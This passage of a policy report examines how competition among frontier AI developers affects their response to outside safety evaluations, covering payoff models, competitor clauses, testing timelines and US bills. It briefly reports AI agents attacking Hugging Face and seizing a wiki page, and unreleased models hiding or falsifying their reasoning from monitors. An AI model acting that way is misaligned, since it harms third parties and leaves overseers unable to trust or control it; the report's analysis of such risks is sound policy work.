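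In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. The paper's lesson is partly reversed when developers can react. If an evaluator confirms that one developer has paused or repaired a flaw, a rival has a reason to do the same. If the evaluator publishes only a ranking that shows the two are close in capability, both might have a reason to hurry.

### When promises help

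Could the two developers simply agree to wait? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safe development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to part of the original example:

- more trust, meaning a higher estimated chance that the rival will wait;
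- a larger gain when both wait (the 50);
- a smaller loss from waiting alone (a payoff closer to 50 than the 30);
- a smaller gain from shipping alone (less than the 55);
- a worse result when both ship (less than the 35).

In the original example, trust alone does not give a developer a reason to wait, because it still gains 5 by shipping even when it is certain its rival will wait. Trust matters once something else has changed the payoffs, as in the industry-wide accident case.

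Developers can have more reason to wait if they face the same choice with each new generation of models. Suppose each waits only if the other has waited every time before. A developer that ships now gains 5 once but loses 15 in every later round, because both will then ship and each will earn 35 instead of 50. Waiting is worthwhile if, after each round, there is more than a one-in-four chance of another. The threat of retaliation works only if developers can see that a rival has ignored a finding. It also fails if one release could put a company so far ahead that it needn't fear retaliation, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could have this effect.

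Developers are more likely to keep a promise if they face a sanction for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates developers that copy whichever strategies are succeeding. Safe development costs more and takes longer, while unsafe developers risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers choose unsafe development even though the group would earn more from safety. Above that range they choose safety anyway, and below it the group earns more by taking the risk.

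Punishing every unsafe developer helped when risk was in the middle range, but at lower risks it suppressed risk-taking that the group would have preferred. Han and colleagues got better results by letting developers choose whether to commit. The commitment took effect only if both sides made it, and a developer that broke it was slowed down as a penalty. When punishment was weak or set the punisher back heavily, some developers made the commitment and then broke it.

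The two-developer example shows why it matters whether a promise to wait is conditional. A developer that promises unconditionally gets 30 if its rival refuses to promise. If the promise binds only when both make it, a developer whose rival refuses is still free to ship, and each gets 35. If both sign and the expected penalty for breaking the promise is above 5, each gets 50, so signing is the sensible choice. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals do, is also conditional, but it carries no penalty and the developer itself decides when the condition applies.

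The warning about over-regulation deserves less weight than the result about sanctions. *To regulate or not* (2019), the theory that Han and colleagues built on, assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that takes it. A 30% chance of disaster may be worth taking for developers as a group if it harms nobody else. Counting harm to the public would make safety worthwhile at much lower risks.

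Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some value even in one company's promise, if it is credible. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on speed, and when one slows down, the others respond by slowing down too. This can't happen in the two-developer example, where shipping is worth 5 more whatever the rival does.

### How competition could reward caution

Customers can remove the reason to ship early. The original example assumes that shipping brings in an extra 20 in sales even though the evaluator has found a flaw. If banks and hospitals refused to buy the flawed model and the extra sales fell to 10, a developer whose rival waited would get 45 by shipping and 50 by waiting. Shipping would also be the worse choice if the rival shipped.

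Buyers can do this only if they know about the flaw and understand it. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers could judge the safety of a complex AI system, any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that press coverage can make safety profitable in a simulated market, but not if the coverage is unreliable, or if it costs too much to follow the coverage or to make products safe. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds that users need to keep checking, because developers can shift more and more risk onto users who come to trust them completely. Published safety findings could therefore help by informing customers, even where published capability scores would intensify a race.

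The extra sales may also be smaller than developers expect. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to enter a market doesn't always do best, because later entrants can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Courts could raise the expected loss of 15 through stricter liability, and if it rose above 20, waiting would be better whatever the rival did. An insurer could have the same effect before any harm occurred by adding more than 5 to the premium of a developer that ships with an unresolved finding. But an insurer that covered the loss and charged everyone the same premium would make shipping more attractive, because the developer would then gain the full 20 by shipping. Neither courts nor insurers work well for the largest disasters,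 because a company can't pay more than it has and the harm may exceed what any insurer can cover.

Staff can also make shipping a flawed model less profitable. The example treats a developer as a single decision-maker that cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, thought this unrealistic. If shipping the model would lead engineers to resign, and replacing them would cost more than 5, the developer would do better to wait. If those engineers joined the more cautious rival, a developer that waited alone would also lose less.

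Investors could push a developer to ship or to wait. An investor that owns shares in only one developer gains from the extra 5 and may press for an early launch. One that owns equal stakes in both cares about their combined earnings, which are 100 if both wait, 85 if one ships and 70 if both do, so it should want both to wait. It might also want them to raise prices together, which is one reason competition authorities distrust shared ownership of competitors.

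Finally, a developer may want a law that requires every company to wait. In the example, where each company decides alone, a rule that reliably made both wait would raise each one's earnings from 35 to 50. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation for this reason and not only from public spirit. A leader that can repair its flaw a month sooner than its rival might gain more, earning 60 under the rule while the rival earns 40. Both would still earn more than with no rule, but a smaller company that couldn't afford the required tests might have to leave the market.

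## What does the record show about competitive pressure?

Competition has changed what developers promise and has probably shortened some of their tests. But there is no well-documented case in which a developer accepted an outside evaluator's warning and went ahead anyway because of a rival. The strongest evidence comes from the companies' own policies, which they can't easily disown. Their actions are also informative, though the reasons for them are often disputed. Claims from anonymous insiders are harder to check, and the fact that two launches fell close together is very little evidence of competitive pressure.

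### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area of risk if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability in that area "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

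The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a criminal can already get working attack code from a rival's model, a filter on OpenAI's model won't stop him. This reasoning is less convincing if OpenAI's model is more capable or has many more users. OpenAI itself also decides whether the overall risk would rise.

Suppose the developer with the faulty hacking filter has the same clause, and a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filter. The developer could announce that a faulty filter is now good enough. The evaluator's finding would still be correct, but the developer's policy would no longer require a repair. The clause prevents a company from becoming the least careful in the industry but allows it to come close.

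OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and it strengthened its safeguards for Astra. But rivals can also influence a release less visibly under the framework, because the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That baseline depends on other companies' models and how well those companies protect them. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much weight the group gave it.

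Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, makes no general promise to delay but includes commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
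| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not on Anthropic's list, but follows from what the other three rows leave out. Competition puts the most pressure on a careful company in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the list doesn't cover, but that leaves it free to decide either way.

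The first two commitments also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research would plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Excellent hacking ability alone would not trigger either commitment.

Other developers have written similar conditions into their frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's was equally dangerous. Either company could therefore accept an evaluator's finding as correct and still discount it by arguing that the danger already existed.

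### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler rule that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The rule normally applied whatever its rivals were doing, but a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning this. First, it could not tell from its tests whether models had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

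Second, governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped its restraint at each threshold would persuade others to act, but this had mostly not happened.

The third reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards its policy would require for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

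None of these three reasons is simply that a rival might win customers, but the company's executives spoke more directly about competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

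Together, these statements are the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment. Anthropic changed its policy because it had come to see pausing alone as useless or harmful, and its argument depends on other developers continuing. In the new policy, it warns that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Technical difficulty alone can't explain the change, because the old policy already required Anthropic to pause if a safeguard proved impossible to build.

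However, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had met the requirements for its existing models on its own and at reasonable cost. So the February decision was about future findings, and nobody has shown that Anthropic made it to avoid acting on a finding it had already received.

Some critics don't think the reasons matter much. Zvi thought press accounts blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but were not wrong. He reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments and asked why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped pledge. Within a week, the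 statement had more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

Anthropic may be right that one company's pause would achieve little, but it may still have broken a promise, as its critics say. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it applies when pausing is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise shortly before then, outsiders learn little from it about what the company will do. Anthropic can reply that it explained itself openly and changed the policy before it faced an expensive pause. That is better than secretly breaking a rule, but the protection is gone either way. In April, Anthropic published a version clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, although that had never been in doubt.

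### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it gave testers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, but testers had only days to examine o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the practice "reckless" and thought this was the time to be more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

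OpenAI had promised to test whether customised versions of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the Financial Times also found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Such testing requires specialised data, further training and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also often worked on intermediate versions of a model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

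OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. There was no set standard for the extra training, and OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods.

Some of this is persuasive. GPT-4 was the first model of its kind, and in 2023 testers had to invent many of the tests they ran. Two years later they could reuse them, so the fall from months to days exaggerates how much testing was lost. In the same month, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. But automation is a poor answer to the complaint about customised models, because the tests on those models were slow and OpenAI had apparently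 skipped them.

An insider who tested a model knows how many days she had, but may only be guessing why management chose the date. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out competition as a cause, since a company may release models more often because its rivals do.

Pre-deployment testing periods have stayed short. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" for the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted under a week. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three launches are too few to establish a trend, and Opus 4.6 may have needed less work because UK AISI already knew its predecessor. Even so, three working days is far less than the 20 business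 days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

### Launch dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, amid what looked like a race. Google's Gemini 3 had topped several rankings the month before, and Sam Altman had declared a "code red", telling staff to put off work on advertising and agents and concentrate on ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the release forward from later in December (cited in Sun, 2025).

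According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI executive acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release but denied that it was the reason for the release date. The model had been "in the works for a while", and selected customers had tried it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Both accounts could be true, because a company can bring forward the launch of a finished model. Neither account shows that OpenAI cut a safety test to launch sooner, though weeks of use by customers such as a legal software company do not replace such a test.

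The clearest case from 2026 is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April, although UK AISI had been unable to "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that evaluations are of limited use if companies are not obliged to act on them. It adds that the problem extends beyond OpenAI.

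This resembles the second row of the opening section's table, in which a developer releases a model without a full retest. The safeguard was unverified, which is different from having failed a test, and a few more days might have settled whether it worked. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI would have waited if Anthropic had announced nothing.

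Release dates alone can't show whether a developer hurried a model out to match a rival, because frontier developers release models so often. Six came out in the three months before the White House cancelled its signing ceremony in May 2026, and at that rate almost any launch will fall within a couple of weeks of a rival's. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. One company may have hurried to match the other, or both may have planned on that date for weeks.

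Late documents are similarly ambiguous evidence of competitive pressure. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was delayed by three weeks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its model card until August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card at all, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A company may launch before its report is ready because it is in a hurry or because it doesn't think the report matters. A late report also deprives the public of information, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the tests were late.

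### When developers held back

Developers sometimes hold back a working model despite competition. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, although it could presumably have sold the model to many more customers. Anthropic has not disclosed what this cost. The restriction was a real sacrifice in such a fast-moving market, but a limited one. The selected organisations could still pay for the model, and the decision brought Anthropic a great deal of attention. By 9 June, the company had put Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, on general release, so it went without a public model of this class for about two months.

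OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was more clearly expensive. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, and this extra computing continues after the pause. Experts had separately told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

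The pause was partial, and smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, some of Astra's training and testing continued under the new controls, while much of the rest stopped. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

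OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop that had little to do with its framework. A group of its agents had just attacked another company, Hugging Face, and carrying on could have led to a second attack, more lawsuits and harsher regulation. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own announcement linked them to the attack. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, in which a different group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

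Still, the pause is evidence against the claim that a leading developer can't slow down alone. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested early in 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulation. Six months later, OpenAI paused for two weeks and then released a new flagship model on 3 September. This doesn't show whether a company could sustain a six-month pause.

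More recently, for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, and whether to train new ones at all.

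Two dozen anonymous employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety. This is a prediction, and so small a group can't be assumed to represent thousands of colleagues. But staff who own shares could lose money if their employer holds back its best products, which makes the warning more credible than a similar one from a rival.

According to the same report, both companies had models that would outperform their own products but had not released them. This is evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which competition pushes companies to release their best models as soon as they can. The companies may be acting out of caution. They may also benefit from keeping a model internal. It doesn't attract customers now, but it can speed up their research while rivals have no chance to study it, which could help them lead in the next generation of models.

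OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic said it had already delayed the pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of a recent model to allow more work on security, but gave no figure for the delay's length or cost.

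### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills reports.

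The letter did not require the companies to give up anything, and the chief executives gave up very little by endorsing a slowdown that would apply to everyone, since none of them had to delay a model. Critics suspect a commercial motive, and David Sacks called the legislative plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

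Their statements fit the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, in which both developers would rather wait but neither wants to wait alone. They also fit a company that wants credit for caution and an excuse for not practising it. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to watch what each company does when a rival stops. OpenAI's two-week pause was a small test. No rival publicly matched it at the time, but rivals had little time to respond, and one whose own agents hadn't attacked anyone might have seen less reason to pause.

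Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants work to begin on tools that would let companies and governments coordinate slowdowns. Such tools would have to let each company verify that the others had stopped. Until they exist, a chief executive's support for a joint slowdown is much better evidence of what the company believes its incentives are than of what it will do.

### The China argument

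American opponents of binding tests often point to a different competitor, China. They argue that tests would delay American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and that the United States would lose its lead in a technology with great military and economic importance. Sacks used a version of this argument against even a voluntary review in May 2026, and Trump cancelled the signing. Anthropic's account of the political climate in February also describes competitiveness taking priority over safety.

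How much required testing would shrink a country's lead depends on the size of the lead and the length of the tests. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Suppose the lead is six months, and a law adds four weeks of testing to every American release. The lead in products on sale would fall to about five months. The loss would stay at about a month even after several releases, as long as developers kept working on the next model while evaluators tested the last. Under a ban on training, the lost time could add up.

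Delaying a model's public release by one month would shorten America's military lead over China by less than a month. American developers can give their own government a model before the public gets it, as several already do. Chinese developers also learn from American models once they are on sale, including by training on their answers, so a later release may delay them too. Competition is a much stronger argument against an evaluation that could block a model indefinitely, or one with a queue, than against a test with a fixed deadline.

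Chinese developers also face government testing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials question the model themselves. Under an accompanying technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions chosen because they warrant refusal. A company that fails can't lawfully launch. China therefore had what this report calls duties of access and compliance for public chatbots before the United States had any testing agreements with developers.

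But these tests mainly serve political control. The standard covers matters such as discrimination and commercial violations, but much of it concerns content that the Communist Party considers a threat. A model could pass by declining to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still help someone break into a bank. Much less is public about whether the Chinese state tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and what it does with the results. Outsiders have tested Chinese models after release. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. This supports the view that Chinese developers take fewer precautions against misuse, but it doesn't follow that American developers should take fewer as well.

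Rivalry with China can also be a reason to hold a model back. Howard Lutnick gave it as one reason for the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the strictest action any American official has taken against a released model. Others use the same rivalry to argue against testing, but if a model would be dangerous in a rival's hands, checking its safeguards before public release seems to be part of competing.

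No developer appears to have publicly cited competition with China as its reason for rejecting a particular evaluator's finding. Companies and officials cite it when opposing laws, an argument that may have had a large effect. The argument may therefore help explain why American developers have so few duties, but it is little evidence of how they respond to evaluators' reports.

### Did competition make anyone ignore an evaluator?

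To show that competition made a developer less willing to follow an evaluation, one would need evidence that the developer received the finding before making its decision and took it seriously. One would also need some reason to think that it would have acted differently without a rival. A developer that rejects a finding only because it doubts the test is not responding to competition. Neither is one that finds the repair too expensive, since a monopolist also loses sales while it waits.

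| Case | Adverse outside finding before the decision? | Who names competition as a reason? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's short tests of o3, April 2025 | None reported | Anonymous sources | Automated tests, more frequent releases |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None reported | Anonymous sources; OpenAI denies that it set the date | The model was already finished |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, February 2026 | None reported | Anthropic | Ambiguous tests, safeguards that one company can't build alone |
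| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards | Nobody on record | Confidence in its own tests, the cost of delay |

No case in the record has both an evaluator's unresolved concern and evidence of competition. GPT-5.5 comes closest to having an unresolved concern, and Anthropic's pledge has the clearest evidence of competition. Amazon's finding on Fable 5 doesn't combine the two either, because Anthropic argued about how much the finding mattered, objecting that weaker models could do the same things. That objection does show how a comparison with rivals can be both technical and commercial.

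A company may have overruled a warning to beat a competitor without the public learning of it. The company would have no reason to announce this, and evaluators have reasons to be discreet. They rely on developers for access and "have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Court cases such as the Raine family's suit over GPT-4o could reveal emails or minutes about a launch date, which would be far better evidence of competitive pressure than the date itself. Evaluators embedded in a company could also see who proposed a delay, who opposed it and why.

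On present evidence, competition probably limits what evaluators can find more than it makes developers reject their findings. A company that gives UK AISI three working days for testing may never have to overrule it, because the testing ends before a tester who needed eight days could break the safeguards. The record would then contain a short report with few problems rather than an ignored warning.

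## Should developers be bound by external evaluations, and how?

Members of Congress have proposed requiring outside tests for the most capable models. None of the leading proposals would let a private evaluator block a release on its own. Any outside power to block a release would belong to a government official, a regulator or a court. The proposals differ mainly on how dangerous a model must be before its release can be blocked, and on whether the developer must wait for the test before launching.

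### The proposals and where they stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Targeted News Service reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

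None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR is the strictest on release, because developers would need approval before launching an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

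OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make testing by CAISI mandatory but leave the government in an advisory role. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* ranks an advisory role as the weakest of the mechanisms it compares for stopping a dangerous deployment, though Fathom campaigns for private evaluators and so has a stake in the comparison. In a framework published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic argued that government should be able to block or deter a deployment if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk.

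The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic says the draft represents its June framework, but an "imminent" risk is much harder to show than the framework's "unacceptable" one.

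Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic called the passage overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Rewriting that passage would not change the threshold for blocking a model.

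| Proposal | Who evaluates | Is testing mandatory? | Who can block a release | If the evaluation is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private evaluators that developers hire | Yes, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | The release goes ahead, and the evaluator may lose its licence |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The regulator, by withholding approval | The release waits for approval |
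| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | The commerce secretary | The release waits for the test |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes | Only the developer | The government cannot hold the model back |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, periodically | The government, by convincing a court | The release goes ahead |

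Most entries in the last column follow from how each scheme works, and a final text could change them by setting a deadline with a default.

Dario Amodei went beyond his company's draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the other plans concentrate on the release date, but a model can speed up its developer's research or carry out an attack long before that date is set.

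Another dispute is whether federal law should limit what states can require of developers. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that combined similar limits on the states with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

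### How the FRONTIER Act would handle a finding

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details how a finding could become an obligation. Its main testing duty covers "very large" developers, defined as those that over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each must hire a federally licensed evaluator and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The evaluator reports to the developer and the government simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer can't withhold a bad report from the government.

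The developer then has 14 days to tell the evaluator in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections. The evaluator has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the evaluator's opinion to the government and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. Missing a step can cost $1 million a day.

This would require developers to respond to an evaluation, and the evaluator would judge the response, but it would not require them to comply. A developer that describes a poor plan on time has responded, and the evaluator can only record that the plan is poor. The penalty is also small for a very large company. A company earning $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million would matter to it. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine is less than 1% of a day's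 revenue.

The stronger power applies in emergencies. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Disobeying a suspension order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

In the earlier example, an evaluator finds a week before launch that the developer's filter against hacking requests is faulty. Under the July text, the developer could still launch on schedule, seven days before its written answer was due. The secretary could intervene only after a preliminary determination that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent, and one faulty filter might not qualify.

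The bill weakens the common defence that a rival's model gives the same answer. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model gives out only if the public can already get it from "a source other than a foundation model".

### Approval before release

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before launch to answer one question: "Is this model safe to release?" Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar measure in 2025, a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

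The main argument for binding developers to external evaluations is that a developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the harm may fall on other people. Some releases are also irreversible, because once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies that it can't recall. Also, if every developer has to wait, none loses customers to a rival by waiting.

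But nobody can yet answer Third Way's question, since no test can show that a safeguard will hold against everyone. An agency that had to certify safety might approve models on weak evidence, which would reassure the public more than the evidence justified. Or it might withhold approval for too long, because the public blames officials more readily for a disaster than for delaying a useful product.

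Grading models by hazard would make approval more workable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes levels like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, each with its own required safeguards. Officials could then check whether a developer had installed the safeguards for, say, level three, instead of having to judge whether the model was safe in general. Somebody would still have to decide what belongs at each level, and the framework's six-month target for this looks optimistic. Third Way also favours tiers, so this proposal refines its position more than it rejects it.

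### Testing without a veto

American transport safety offers the best argument for OpenAI's approach. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. A transport secretary who receives a recommendation has 90 days to accept it, accept part of it or refuse it, and must explain any refusal. The board reports that recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. An investigator that can't force changes has little reason to soften its reports, and companies have less reason to fight them.

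The comparison is limited because the advice would go to different recipients. Many of the board's recommendations go to a regulator that can ground an aircraft. If CAISI had only an advisory role, the company it criticised would decide whether to act, without a comparable threat of enforcement. The United States has roughly this arrangement now, apart from compulsory access, and developers have publicly credited an outside finding with a specific fix in only a small minority of serious cases.

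OpenAI's blueprint is also incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that it covers the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress enacted the plan as written, states could lose their powers years before the federal tests worked.

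Compulsory testing would still be better than testing by invitation, because an evaluator who doesn't need the developer's goodwill can publish a harsher report. Also requiring developers to respond within a fixed time would bring the plan much closer to the transport model without giving anyone a veto.

### Licensed private evaluators

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think government alone cannot build the tests fast enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that funding CAISI would not be enough because "the tests don't exist yet", and that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to create them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that the bill avoids writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be outdated. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set the conditions for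 a licence and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent.

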